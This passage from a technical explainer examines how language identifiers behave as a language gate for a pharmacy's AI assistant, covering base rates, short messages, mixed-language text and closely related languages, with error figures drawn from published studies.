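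The formula for the gate has the same structure, with "admitted" as the label, the whole scope as the language and a as the false positive rate. The out-of-scope share is 1 minus the precision. Imbalance ruined the web corpora because the languages in that example are extremely rare, but it makes the pharmacy's admitted messages look clean because the scope covers 97% of all its messages.

Precision falls when a language makes up a smaller share of the texts, as in the earlier test with Spanish messages, because additional texts outside the language add false positives but no correct labels. Recall is calculated only from texts in the language, and the false positive rate only from texts outside it, so neither changes merely because one group grows. Caswell and colleagues therefore recommend reporting these two measures instead of precision, and Kargaran and colleagues warn that if a language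 makes up 1% of the texts, a false positive rate of 1% can produce a corpus that is half noise.

Fedorova and colleagues' results for Bosnian show the same effect on a small scale. OpenLID-v3 had a false positive rate of 0.23 on a set of Twitter users and 0.22 on the parliamentary sentences, but its precision was 37% on the first and 12% on the second. Bosnian made up about 15% of the labels in the Twitter set and 6% in the parliamentary one. Higher recall on Twitter (76% against 48%) explains only part of the difference, since precision there would still have been about 27% with a recall of 48%.

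The false positive rate also depends partly on the mix of languages. Caswell and colleagues note in a footnote that it varies with how common the *other* languages are relative to one another. Only the rate for a single pair, such as the share of English sentences labelled Nigerian Pidgin, is completely independent of the mix. A developer can deal with this by recording a separate rate of wrong admission for each untested language.

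Even these error rates can change with the kind of text, so base rates do not explain all of the errors in the crawl. About half of the supposed Oromo corpus was English sentences that used the word "essay" at least three times, because "essa" is one of the most common character sequences in Oromo, a language of East Africa. Most of the corpus for Varhadi, an Indian language, was text from badly decoded PDF files. Clean test sentences contain little of either, so the test didn't predict how often the identifier would make such mistakes on the web.

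The figure of about 5% describes mostly lower-resource languages in a 2020 web crawl, not the accuracy of identifiers in general. In the same study, Caswell and colleagues raised the median to 71.2% with a transformer trained partly on the crawled text. Many of the errors in the crawl, such as English sentences labeled Oromo, would have been wrong refusals at the pharmacy rather than wrong admissions.

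### The identifier's own assumptions about the mix

The pharmacy's mix of languages also affects the results because an identifier's output depends partly on assumptions about how common each language is. Dent and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, under which an identifier should choose the language ℓ that maximizes P(X | ℓ)P(ℓ). Here P(X | ℓ) is the probability of the text X given the language, and P(ℓ) is the prior, the probability of the language before anyone looks at the text.

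In their example, English has a prior of 0.40 and a rare language has one of 0.000001. If a text fits the rare language 100 times better than it fits English, English is still 4,000 times more probable, because its prior is 400,000 times larger. An identifier with such priors would hardly ever detect the rare language, but its overall accuracy would barely suffer because so few texts are in that language.

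For a gate that covers only common languages, priors of this kind produce more wrong admissions and fewer wrong refusals. Weighting every language equally in training, as Caswell and colleagues did, tends to do the opposite, because it makes the identifier more likely to label an ordinary English sentence as a rare language. A developer who compares two identifiers by accuracy alone could easily miss this difference, even though it determines which error the pharmacy's customers will experience.

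Dent and colleagues argue that identifiers should use local priors, which reflect how common each language is in the place where a text appears. Louisiana Creole, for example, is extremely rare worldwide but common in online groups devoted to reviving it. CLD2 let users supply hints such as the expected language or the web address, but fastText and CLD3 have no easy way to use them. Users can restrict the newer identifiers to a few candidate languages, but Dent and colleagues warn that the results can be unstable.

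Local priors make sense for a service that wants to recognize as many of its users' languages as possible, but for a safety gate they involve a trade-off. Setting the priors to reflect that the pharmacy's customers nearly always write in English, Spanish or Hindi would probably prevent many of the 19,400 wrong refusals, but it would also make the identifier more likely to label a Catalan question as Spanish.

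## Very short messages and messages that mix languages

Identifiers such as GlotLID and OpenLID score a message by averaging the scores of its words. This works well for a full sentence in one language, but in a message of two or three words, a single odd word can change the label. In a message that uses two languages, the average may fit only the language with more words, or neither language.

### Why a few words are not enough

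An identifier can be unreliable on single words and still reliable on sentences, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that words in Spanish messages score an average of 2 points higher for Spanish than for Portuguese, and that this lead has a standard deviation of 4 points. If the words vary independently, which they don't in real messages, averaging over n of them divides the standard deviation by √n. With a normal distribution, Portuguese then scores higher on 31% of single words, 16% of four-word messages and 2% of sixteen-word messages.

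Radoła and colleagues found such a gap in GlotLID. It gave the correct language a mean probability of 0.98 on sentences from the FLORES benchmark but only 0.31 on single words, and for most words the probability was close to 0. The label can still be right when the probability is low, because the correct language may still rank first. But English was among GlotLID's ten most likely languages for only 78% of English words. GlotLID labelled the message "i the same lady how u doing" as Norwegian, which was also its top label for "same" and for "lady".

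Besides averaging, another cause is that developers usually train identifiers on whole sentences, so a bad score for one word has little effect in training if the rest of the sentence makes up for it. Radoła and colleagues therefore trained LiteLID, a new identifier for 125 languages in Latin script, on both sentences and single words cut from them. The mean probability of the correct language rose to 0.50 on single words and was 0.96 on sentences. On texts of 6 to 10 characters, LiteLID's F1 was 0.14 higher than GlotLID's, and training on single words didn't make it worse on longer texts. The shorter list of languages doesn't explain the gain, because a version with the same 125 labels that was trained only on sentences scored almost the same as GlotLID.

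### Accuracy by length

In *Language Identification with a Reciprocal Rank Classifier*, Widdows and Brew (2021) tested four identifiers on Wikipedia text in 22 languages. They cut the text into pieces of about 16, 64 or 256 characters without splitting any words. The F1 scores below are for fastText's own identifier, restricted to those 22 languages.

| | 16 characters | 64 characters | 256 characters |
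|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 22 languages | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| English | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Spanish | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Portuguese | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Hindi | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Hindi scores well at every length because no other language in the test uses its script. The low English scores are partly an artefact of the test, which labels each piece with the language of the Wikipedia it came from. Every Wikipedia contains English names and phrases, so some of the "errors" are correct labels. This can't fully explain the low scores, because Widdows and Brew's own identifier reached 0.78 for English on the shortest pieces of the same text. That identifier gives each language points for the words it recognizes, with more points for more frequent words, and it can decline to answer.

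Because F1 combines recall and precision, a developer can't tell from a score of 0.47 whether a gate would mainly refuse English-speaking customers or mainly admit people writing in other languages.

Accuracy also rises with text length in easier tests. *Language Identification via Compositional Data Analysis* (2026) presents a new classifier and tests it on just six languages. The classifier's accuracy was 84.0% on texts under 50 characters, 95.6% on texts of 50 to 150 characters and 100% on longer ones. The pharmacy customer's Spanish question about ibuprofen has 45 characters, so it would fall in the shortest group.

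When a text is short, classifiers seem to confuse related languages before they confuse language families. In *Improved Text Language Identification for the South African Languages* (2017), a classifier placed 15-character strings in the right language family 99.2% of the time, but identified the exact language only 93.0% of the time. The paper suggests that knowing the family may be enough for a program to act on a short sentence, but it wouldn't be enough for a language gate whose safety case covers only one language in that family.

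Benchmarks can hide poor performance on very short messages. In the web benchmark by Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, the average text is around 200 characters long for most languages, so its scores are weak evidence of accuracy on two-word replies. Some tests do use very short texts, but one described in the survey *Automatic Language Identification in Texts* took its strings of 5 to 21 characters from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. According to the survey, search queries and microblogs are likely to be less grammatical and well-formed.

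### Short messages in real chats

Widdows and Brew work at LivePerson, whose customer service chats are much closer to the pharmacy's messages. "Please" is the 11th most frequent word in its English chats but only the 9,969th in English Wikipedia. "Yes" and "thanks" each appear in more than 1.5% of LivePerson's messages, but the first version of their word list missed both because it stopped at the 5,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia. Adding frequent chat words raised accuracy on sample messages by 7.9% but made results on tweets slightly worse, so a developer can't assume that an improvement for one kind of informal text will carry over to another.

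The errors on short messages also affect some groups of customers more than others. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) compared language identifiers on social media messages associated with African-American and with white users. Accuracy was generally excellent for messages of at least ten words or other tokens. On extremely short messages, accuracy was 6.6 to 19.7 percentage points lower for the African-American group, depending on the identifier. Those identifiers are now old, but the result is a good reason to measure wrong refusals separately for different groups of English speakers.

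With an identifier like GlotLID, short messages probably cause more wrong refusals than wrong admissions. Only a few of its roughly 2,000 labels are in the pharmacy's scope, so a short message that gets a more or less random label will usually be refused, even if it is in English. The refusal is correct when the message is in an untested language. The exceptions are messages that resemble English, Spanish or Hindi, where the errors are not random.

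### Does "ja" have a right label?

Some short messages don't contain enough information for any system to identify their language, so more training data can't help. *Are you speaking my languages?* gives the example of "ja", a word in more than ten languages. It means "yes" in German and Swedish and "I" in Polish and Croatian, and in Spanish chats it is a short laugh.

Widdows and Brew give the example of "No", which could be a reply in at least English, Spanish or Italian. They argue that if an identifier labels it as most likely Spanish, the result reflects only a bias in the training data. The preceding question would show which language was meant, but an identifier that receives only the latest message can't use it.

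"Ja" has no single right label on its own, though it usually does within a conversation. Test sets still assign a label to such texts. In a collection of tweets that Widdows and Brew used, "dreaming" is labeled Chinese, so an identifier that returns English is marked wrong. Part of the error rate on very short texts therefore comes from labels that no identifier could infer from the text.

For a gate, the ambiguity matters only if some of the possible languages are within the declared scope and others are outside it. "No" could be English or Spanish, which the pharmacy covers, or Italian, which it doesn't. If the assistant has just asked in English whether the customer is allergic to penicillin, "No" means the same in all three languages, so refusing the message would not protect the customer. "Ja" is riskier because a German speaker would be confirming the allergy, while a Spanish speaker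 may only be laughing at the question.

### How a mixed message gets one label

People often mix languages in informal writing. *MaskLID* (Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze, 2024) cites an estimate that about 3.5% of tweets are mixed. Suppose a customer writes a message with seven words in Spanish and three in German, and the identifier has labels for Spanish, Portuguese and German. The scores are again invented.

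| | Spanish | Portuguese | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of each Spanish word | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Score of each German word | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Average over the ten words | 5.6 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Probability | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

The identifier labels the message Spanish, so the pharmacy's gate admits it. German makes up three tenths of the words but gets a probability of only 3%. It ranks below Portuguese, which the customer didn't use, because Portuguese fits the Spanish words fairly well. If the customer had sent only the three German words, the identifier would have labelled them German with near certainty and the gate would have refused them. Someone could therefore get German text past the gate by adding enough Spanish words.

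When a message mixes two languages, averaging the scores of its words can also favor a third language that doesn't appear in it. If half of the words score 8 for Spanish and 0 for German, and the other half score the reverse, both languages average 4. A language that scores 5 on every word then has the highest average.

This may be partly why GlotLID missed both languages in 292 of 712 Nepali–English tweets that Kargaran and colleagues tested. But the Nepali in these tweets was written in Latin letters, which probably explains much of the failure, since GlotLID also recognized only 72 of 197 tweets written entirely in Nepali. It missed both languages in only 6 of 333 Turkish–English messages.

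### Exact and partial matches

Researchers test identifiers on mixed messages by comparing the languages returned with the languages the message contains. An exact match includes all of the message's languages and no others, while a partial match gets only some of them right. An identifier that returns a single label can never exactly match a mixed message. In *Code-Switched Language Identification is Harder Than You Think*, Burchell, Birch and colleagues (2024) framed the task this way, allowing several labels for each sentence. They tested three models and concluded that no current approach was adequate.

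DIVERS-Bench, by Ojo and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. They tested five identifiers on ten language pairs. Nine pair English with German, Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam, Chinese or one of two varieties of Arabic, and the tenth is Basque and Spanish. Because the identifiers return probabilities that add up to 1, Ojo and colleagues took the two most likely languages as the answer for each message.

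Of the 50 exact-match scores, 37 were below 1%. The best was OpenLID's 16.0% on Basque–Spanish, followed by GlotLID's 11.9% on the same pair. No identifier reached 0.5% on English–Hindi. The invented example above shows one way the top-two method can fail, since a close relative of the dominant language can easily rank second.

Most partial-match scores were between 45% and 50%, which suggests that the identifiers usually found one of the two languages in a message. The paper's formula scores each message by dividing the number of correct labels by the number of different languages in the correct and predicted sets combined. If a message is in English and Hindi and the identifier returns only English, it scores 50%. The scores don't quite fit the top-two method, because a wrong second label would reduce the score to 33%. They are too unclear to estimate a gate's error rate.

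Ojo and colleagues also list the language that each identifier predicted most often for each language pair. All five identifiers most often predicted English for Tamil–English messages, and four of the five most often predicted German for English–German messages. A gate that covers only English would therefore probably admit many of the Tamil–English messages but tend to refuse the English–German ones.

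A developer could instead accept every language whose probability exceeds some threshold. *Code-Switching Spoken Language Identification as Multi-Label Set Prediction* (2026), a paper on speech, explains that taking a fixed number of labels assumes the number of languages is known, while the best threshold varies across languages and kinds of material. Both methods also had problems with text in Radoła and colleagues' test. Taking the top two labels was wrong for every single-language message because it always returns two languages. A threshold of 0.1 with LiteLID gave the right answer for 94% of the single-language messages but only 15% of the mixed ones.

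### Masking the dominant language

MaskLID adds a loop around an existing identifier and needs no further training. Kargaran and colleagues illustrate the problem with a sentence in which eleven Turkish words come before "falling in love at a coffee shop". OpenLID's first choice for the whole sentence is Turkish, followed by North Azerbaijani, Crimean Tatar, Turkmen and Tosk Albanian. English comes 15th. MaskLID then works as follows:

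1. It takes the top label for the whole message, in this case Turkish.
2. It ranks the languages for each word separately and removes every word for which Turkish is among the top three. This leaves "film" and the seven English words.
3. If the remaining text is longer than a minimum length, normally 20 bytes (about 20 characters in Latin script), it runs the identifier again. OpenLID now returns English with a probability of 0.9999.
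4. It stops when too little text remains or when it has found the maximum number of languages, which was two in the experiments.

The loop removes words for which Turkish comes second or third because single-word scores are unreliable. Radoła and colleagues give the example of a German sentence in which some words fit Dutch slightly better than German. If the loop removed only the words for which German came first, it could report Dutch as a second language based on the remaining words.

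GlotLID found exactly the right two languages in 4 of the 333 Turkish–English messages on its own and in 91 with MaskLID. The number rose from 5 to 29 of 253 for Hindi–English and from 0 to 22 of 712 for Nepali–English. Even with MaskLID, GlotLID missed most of the mixtures. MaskLID also made GlotLID less accurate on single-language messages, reducing the number of English messages labeled only as English from 486 to 459 of 508.

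Many of the misses occur because the part in the second language is often very short, which causes the same problem as short messages do. The English part averaged about 18 bytes in the Turkish–English messages that MaskLID with GlotLID labelled as Turkish only, and 42 bytes in those where it found both languages. In one of the failures, the only English word is "status". Given that word alone, OpenLID returns Norwegian and GlotLID returns Kinyarwanda, so lowering the minimum length would let in more wrong labels like these. Raising the minimum from 20 to 25 bytes corrected 14 of the English-only messages but reduced exact matches on Turkish–English messages from 91 to 67.

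### Choosing both languages at once

MaskLID removes the words it assigns to the dominant language before it looks for another one, and it can't correct an early mistake. Radoła and colleagues found that, even with LiteLID, it assigned no language to 23% of the words in their test. In one French–Wolof message, it wrongly assigned the French words "vraiment" and "préssion" to Wolof, a language of Senegal, which left too little French for it to detect.

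Their alternative chooses the languages for all the words together. It uses integer linear programming, a standard method for finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices under fixed conditions. In its basic form, the program maximizes

Σₗ Σₜ cₗₜ yₗₜ

Here cₗₜ is the score of word t for language l, and yₗₜ is 1 if the program assigns the word to that language and 0 if it doesn't. Each word can have at most one language, and the message can have at most a set number of languages, such as two.

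In the Spanish–German example, choosing only Spanish gives a total of 7 × 8 = 56. Adding Portuguese doesn't increase it, because Spanish scores higher on the seven Spanish words and both languages score 0 on the German ones. Adding German raises the total to 56 + 3 × 8 = 80, because German clearly scores highest on its own three words. The program therefore chooses Spanish and German, even though German had a very low average score.

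The basic program nearly always reports two languages, even when a message has only one. If one word in a Spanish message scores 1 point higher for Portuguese, adding Portuguese raises the total by 1. The fuller version therefore subtracts a penalty for each language and gives less weight to the second one. A penalty of 10 points, for example, would rule out Portuguese here but keep the German, which adds 24.

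Radoła and colleagues tested the program on eight language pairs and ten single languages. They tuned it once for mixed messages, once for single-language messages, and once for a balance of the two. The table gives the average share of exact matches.

| Method | Mixed messages | Single-language messages |
|---|---|---|
| GlotLID, one label | 0% | 97% |
| GlotLID with MaskLID | 29% | 80% |
| LiteLID with MaskLID | 39% | 94% |
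| LiteLID with integer program, tuned for single-language messages | 42% | 96% |
| LiteLID with integer program, balanced | 54% | 88% |
| LiteLID with integer program, tuned for mixed messages | 67% | 4% |

Better word scores account for much of the progress. Replacing GlotLID with LiteLID improved MaskLID on both mixed and single-language messages before the integer program was introduced. The balanced program then did much better on mixed messages and somewhat worse on single-language ones. Its results range from 81% on Turkish–German and 78% on Turkish–English to 36% on Spanish–English and 34% on Hindi–English.

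The pharmacy's messages would probably be harder than the test sentences, because the test left out texts shorter than 20 characters and many of its single-language sentences came from FLORES, which is much cleaner than chat. The balanced program is fast enough for a gate. It took about 25 seconds for 80 sentences on a desktop computer, or roughly 0.3 seconds each.

### Three rules for a gate

The pharmacy's customer might add a few words in Catalan to her question: "¿Puedo tomar ibuprofeno con este antibiótico si estic embarassada?" The last three words, which mean "if I am pregnant", can change the right answer, and they are in a language that nobody tested. The identifier would very likely label the whole message Spanish.

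Suppose a message is in scope only if every part of it is in a tested language. This leaves open whether separate tests in English and Spanish also cover a message that mixes the two. Under this definition, the developer could choose one of three rules.

| Rule | Typical wrong admission | Typical wrong refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Admit if the dominant language is covered | A short but important clause in an uncovered language | A covered message that gets the wrong label |
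| Refuse if the identifier finds any uncovered language | A clause too short for the identifier to detect | A covered message with a name or loan word, or with a second language that isn't there |
| Admit only if every span has a covered label | An uncovered span that gets a covered label | A covered message with any word or span that the identifier can't place |

The first rule is the ordinary gate, which gives each message one language label. It needs no extra software and rarely refuses a covered message by mistake, but it ignores the smaller part of every mixed message.

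*Are you speaking my languages?* applies the second rule to the output of speech recognition systems, counting a violation whenever the output contains a language outside the expected set. In the paper's tests, word-by-word language checks found violations even in correct human transcripts, partly because of loan words such as "Kindergarten" and names such as "Versace". A pharmacy's messages are full of brand names, so its gate would have the same problem.

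Radoła and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how many errors the second rule would cause. Suppose that, of 10,000 messages, 9,650 are entirely in Spanish and 350 are mostly in Spanish with a part in an uncovered language, matching the 3.5% estimated for Twitter. In the worst case, every error on an entirely Spanish message would lead to a refusal, and every error on a mixed message would hide the uncovered part.

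| Rule and method | Wrong refusals, at most | Wrong admissions, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant language, LiteLID with one label | 97 | 350 |
| Any uncovered language, program tuned for single-language messages | 386 | 203 |
| Any uncovered language, balanced program | 1,158 | 161 |
| Any uncovered language, program tuned for mixed messages | 9,264 | 116 |

The actual number of wrong refusals would be lower, since a falsely detected second language is sometimes English, which the pharmacy covers. Still, wrong refusals rise quickly. Switching from one label to the program tuned for single-language messages prevents 147 wrong admissions but adds 289 wrong refusals, or about two for each admission prevented. Switching from that program to the balanced one prevents only 42 more wrong admissions and adds 772 wrong refusals, or about 18 for each admission prevented. The version that is best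 at finding mixtures would refuse almost everyone.

The third rule is stricter because it requires a covered label for every part of the message, while the second refuses a message only if the identifier detects an uncovered language. If the identifier ignored a leftover word such as "status" as too short, the message would pass the second rule but fail the third. The third rule therefore catches text that the second misses, but it makes the gate depend on labels for very short pieces of text. If each word of a covered nine-word message independently had a 98% chance of getting a covered label, the message would pass 83% of the time. At 95% per word, it would pass 63% of the time. Longer spans would make the labels more reliable, but a longer span can contain two languages.

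Even the third rule might let the question about pregnancy through. "Si" is also a Spanish word, and "embarassada" closely resembles the Spanish "embarazada", so an identifier could easily label both as Spanish. That would leave only "estic", and five letters are very little evidence for identifying a language.

For the pharmacy, the second rule with the program tuned for single-language messages looks like the most reasonable choice, if the developer can accept the extra refusals. The safety case would still have to state how many mixed messages get through, which could be more than half based on the figures above.

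## Closely related languages and dialects

The Catalan words in the customer's question about pregnancy could pass the gate because they look so much like Spanish. Related languages share many words and spell many others almost the same way, so an identifier has few character sequences to tell them apart. While building CHALIS, their test set of difficult texts, Tichý and Libovický compared lists of the 10,000 most frequent words in each language. Spanish and Catalan share 1,623 of these words, Czech and Slovak 2,339, Portuguese and Galician 3,491, and Danish and Norwegian 4,266.

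Some whole sentences are the same in two languages. "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem") is correct in both Czech and Slovak. The text alone doesn't show which language the writer meant, so an identifier gives the sentence the same label in either case.

When a sentence could belong to either of two closely related languages, the label an identifier returns depends partly on its training data. Suppose that, of every 100 training sentences that could be either Czech or Slovak, 60 are labeled Czech and 40 Slovak. The average training error (cross-entropy) is lowest when the identifier gives Czech a probability of 0.6. The error is 0.67 at that probability, compared with 0.98 if the identifier gives Czech 0.9. But the identifier returns only the most likely label, so it labels all of these sentences Czech. A moderate imbalance in the training data can therefore produce a much larger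 imbalance in the labels.

### How four identifiers split shared sentences

To find sentences like the Czech and Slovak one, Tichý and Libovický searched news and Wikipedia text for sentences made up entirely of shared words. They scored each sentence for plausibility in both languages, removed those made up mostly of names, and kept the best 1,200 for each language pair. Native speakers and advanced students then judged whether each sentence was valid in their language. Czech, Slovak and Danish had two annotators each, and a sentence in these languages was kept only if both agreed.

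The annotators accepted 1,143 Portuguese–Galician sentences as valid in both languages, 655 Czech–Slovak, 642 Spanish–Catalan and 459 Danish–Norwegian. The table shows the percentage of these sentences that each identifier assigned to each language. Where the two figures for a pair add up to less than 100, the identifier assigned the rest to languages outside the pair.

| Pair | fastText | OpenLID | GlotLID | CLD3 |
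|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech / Slovak | 38 / 62 | 91 / 9 | 83 / 17 | 71 / 21 |
| Spanish / Catalan | 76 / 15 | 72 / 1 | 81 / 12 | 55 / 34 |
| Portuguese / Galician | 85 / 15 | 68 / 31 | 97 / 2 | 50 / 47 |
| Norwegian / Danish | 56 / 43 | 67 / 29 | 57 / 43 | 44 / 50 |

(Tichý and Libovický write that both OpenLID and GlotLID assigned over 90% of the Czech–Slovak sentences to Czech, but their own table has 83% for GlotLID.)

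All four identifiers were biased toward Spanish over Catalan and Portuguese over Galician, although CLD3's bias toward Portuguese was slight. The split between Danish and Norwegian, which have about 5 million speakers each, was fairly even. These results fit the explanation that unequal training data causes the bias. But fastText was biased toward Slovak over Czech, even though Slovak has about half as many speakers, so the number of speakers can't be the only cause.

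For the pharmacy, the Spanish–Catalan row matters most. GlotLID mislabelled 19% of the Spanish sentences in this pair, OpenLID 28% and CLD3 45%. Most of these errors would lead to a wrong refusal, the exception being sentences labelled English. OpenLID hardly ever chose Catalan, but it chose a language outside the pair for 27% of the sentences, so a developer who checked only for confusion with Catalan would miss nearly all of OpenLID's errors. The percentages don't show how often customers would have this problem, because Tichý and Libovický deliberately chose difficult sentences, which average only six words in this pair.

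CHALIS also includes sentences that consist of shared words but are valid in only one language of the pair, so each has one correct label. On these, the F1 scores for Spanish were 0.93 for fastText, 0.96 for OpenLID, 0.94 for GlotLID and 0.84 for CLD3. These scores are of little use for estimating how often an identifier would wrongly admit text as Spanish. Tichý and Libovický left out any language with only a few such sentences, including Catalan, so the test has no Catalan-only sentences that an identifier could mistake for Spanish. Precision is therefore probably close to 1. If so, GlotLID's F1 of 0.94 means a recall of about 0.89, and it mislabels about one in nine of the Spanish-only sentences.

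### Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian

Speakers of Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian can mostly understand one another. The test on parliamentary debates by Fedorova and colleagues shows how a gate would perform if it accepted only one of the three languages. The share of sentences in that language that it would wrongly refuse is 100% minus the recall, and it would wrongly admit sentences in the other two languages at the false positive rate.

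| Language in scope | Identifier | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnian | OpenLID-v3 | 48% | 12% | 22% |
| Bosnian | GlotLID | 44% | 10% | 26% |
| Croatian | OpenLID-v3 | 79% | 87% | 13% |
| Croatian | GlotLID | 90% | 81% | 24% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | OpenLID-v3 | 54% | 95% | 2% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | GlotLID | 32% | 97% | 1% |

A gate for Croatian would refuse fewer Croatian sentences with GlotLID than with OpenLID-v3, but would admit almost twice as many Bosnian and Serbian ones. A gate for Serbian would wrongly admit very few sentences with either identifier, but would refuse 46% of Serbian sentences with OpenLID-v3 and 68% with GlotLID. A gate for Bosnian would hardly be usable, because it would refuse more than half of the Bosnian sentences and still admit about a quarter of the Croatian and Serbian ones.

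The results also depend on the kind of text. On posts by Twitter users, GlotLID's precision for Croatian fell to 36%, while OpenLID-v3's was 80%, though these figures are rough because the test had only 22 Croatian users. Recall for Serbian was low for both, at 31% for OpenLID-v3 and 24% for GlotLID.

OpenLID-v3 added a label for Serbian in Latin script, but this only partly solved the problem in the web corpus where half of the text labeled Bosnian was Serbian. A Croatian speaker corrected the labels of a sample from this corpus and found 110 Serbian documents. OpenLID-v3 identified half of them as Serbian, while GlotLID, which also has the label, identified four.

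Fedorova and colleagues then looked for the causes of the errors on the parliamentary debates by inspecting up to 50 mislabelled texts for each kind of confusion, such as Croatian labelled as Bosnian. They used only labels on which OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID agreed.

| Cause | Share of inspected errors |
|---|---|
| Ungrammatical or very colloquial sentences | 22.5% |
| No apparent cause, although the text had clear markers of its language | 22.2% |
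| Shared words outweighed a distinctive spelling | 20.5% |
| Nothing in the text distinguished the languages | 19.9% |
| Names | 6.1% |
| Older word forms that Croatian once shared with Serbian | 5.8% |
| The word "da" | 1.7% |
| The speaker used a minority language, which the identifier recognized | 1.2% |

When an identifier averages over a text, shared words can outweigh a clear difference in spelling. Standard Serbian has "videti" (to see) and "mleko" (milk), while Bosnian and Croatian have "vidjeti" and "mlijeko". A human reader can often tell Serbian from the other two by one such word. But the text may also contain a word like "obavezno" (necessarily), which has the same form in Serbian and Bosnian but a different one in Croatian. The identifiers often confused Serbian and Bosnian in such texts despite the clear spelling.

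The word "da" causes errors in telling Croatian from Serbian because it has two uses. "I will vote" is "ću glasati" in Croatian but "ću da glasam" in Serbian, so "da" can be a sign of Serbian. But "da" also means "that" in both languages, and a Croatian sentence that uses it several times in this sense can be mislabeled as Serbian.

For about a fifth of the inspected errors, then, a perfect identifier couldn't have done better, because the text had no distinguishing features or the test's own label was wrong. Most of the others had a right answer that the identifiers missed. (These shares are not the natural frequencies, since Fedorova and colleagues inspected roughly equal numbers of each common confusion.)

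Language identification is usually more accurate on longer texts, but not always. In a test on news articles, the Croatian articles that GlotLID labelled correctly averaged 1,833 characters, while those it mislabelled as Bosnian averaged 534. For Serbian, the correctly labelled articles averaged 3,694 characters, but those mislabelled as Bosnian averaged 6,129. Fedorova and colleagues suggest that the many words shared by Serbian and Bosnian have a stronger effect in longer texts.

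Fedorova and colleagues also tried adding a specialized identifier for each group of related languages, to make the final choice whenever the main identifier returned a language from that group. This made no significant difference on two general benchmarks. Those benchmarks are a poor test of related languages, as the researchers argue, but the specialized identifiers also had no new training data, so better data may help more. *Robust Language Identification for Romansh Varieties* (2026) presents an identifier for the closely related varieties of Romansh, which has about 40,000 speakers in Switzerland, and attributes the identifier's success to carefully designed features and suitable training data.

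### What counts as an error

A wrong label in a test may not be an error for the gate. That depends on the scope and also on why the identifier's label differs from the test's.

| Situation | Example | When the gate makes an error |
|---|---|---|
| The text is in one language and gets the label of another | A Serbian text with "videti" labelled Bosnian | When only one of the two languages is in scope |
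| The text is valid in both languages | "Je to obrovský problém" | When at least one of the languages is in scope and the gate refuses the text |
| People disagree about whether the two are separate languages | Serbian and Montenegrin | Unclear until the developer says which varieties the scope includes |

Under the rule for shared sentences, a gate whose scope includes Czech but not Slovak is right to admit "Je to obrovský problém" from a Slovak customer. A Czech customer would write exactly the same letters, so counting her message as a wrong admission would put the same text both inside and outside the scope. Her language starts to matter with her next message, which may be valid only in Slovak.

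Tests that allow only one right label per text count many harmless disagreements as errors. Keleg and Magdy (2023), in *Arabic Dialect Identification under Scrutiny*, give a formula for the highest accuracy that an identifier can expect on such a test:

maximum accuracy = P₁ + P₂/2 + P₃/3 + …

Here P₁ is the share of sentences valid in only one dialect, P₂ the share valid in two, and so on. If 60% of the sentences are valid in one dialect and 40% in two, the maximum is 60% + 20%, or 80%. The formula assumes the test's labels are spread evenly over the valid dialects. If the test nearly always used the same one of two valid labels, an identifier could learn this pattern and score higher.

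Arabic dialects overlap heavily. In one collection of translations that Keleg and Magdy cite, "Where is the station?" has the same wording in the dialects of 12 countries. They trained an identifier to distinguish the dialects of 18 countries, and its accuracy on tweets was 51%. Speakers of seven dialects then checked 490 tweets that the identifier was thought to have wrongly assigned to their dialect, and judged 325 of them (66%) to be valid in it. Counting these as correct raised the average F1 for the seven dialects from 0.56 to 0.72. The 66% may be somewhat too high because only one speaker judged each dialect and, as Keleg and Magdy note, annotators tend to claim too many sentences for their own dialect.

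In a later study with more annotators, *Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP*, Keleg, Goldwater and Magdy (2025) also found a large overlap between dialects. Three speakers from each of 11 countries judged whether 978 tweets in dialect were valid in their own dialect, and the majority decided for each country. The study grouped the countries into five regions, such as the Levant and the Gulf, and found that 56% of the tweets were valid in more than one region and 12% in all five. Longer tweets tended to be valid in fewer dialects, but the correlation was weak (−0.28), and many tweets of 16 to 25 words were valid in several.

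Overlap between languages doesn't account for every error, though. When Fedorova and colleagues accepted any valid language for each of the Twitter users, OpenLID-v3 was still right for only 46% of them and GlotLID for 41%. The share of harmless disagreements therefore has to be measured separately for each group of languages.

Researchers on Arabic have begun to ask systems for every correct label instead of just one. In *NADI 2024* (2024), a shared task in which teams compete on the same data, systems had to name every country whose dialect fits a sentence. Training such systems is difficult because most existing data have one label per sentence. *Curriculum Learning and Pseudo-Labeling Improve the Generalization of Multi-Label Arabic Dialect Identification* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to choose negative examples. A tweet labeled Egypt, for example, may also be valid Sudanese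 Arabic.

Keleg and Magdy propose a separate yes-or-no classifier for each dialect, much like the one-model-per-language design described earlier. With a working Spanish classifier of this kind, the pharmacy's gate would accept all the sentences shared by Spanish and Catalan and reject those valid only in Catalan. But the developer would have to train the classifier on many Catalan-only sentences, and CHALIS had too few of these even for a test.

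The boundary between languages is sometimes a matter of convention. *The Arabic Generality Score* (2025) describes the differences between Arabic dialects as gradual. Keleg and colleagues note that one standard catalogue of the world's languages lists 37 Arabic dialects and another lists 28. Norwegian has two written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk. A native speaker who reviewed a Nynorsk test set for Fedorova and colleagues found that 40% of the samples were also valid Bokmål.

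A gate has to treat two closely related varieties as either the same language or different ones, even where linguists haven't settled the question. GlotLID has a label for Montenegrin, but OpenLID-v3 doesn't. If a developer declares Serbian as the scope and doesn't mention Montenegrin, a gate using GlotLID will refuse some messages that a gate using OpenLID-v3 would admit as Serbian. The identifier's label set would then determine whether Montenegrin is in scope, a decision that belongs in the safety case. Merging the labels, as OpenLID-v3 does with eight Arabic dialects, avoids the dispute, but the developer still needs evidence on each variety.

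### Dialects refused as foreign

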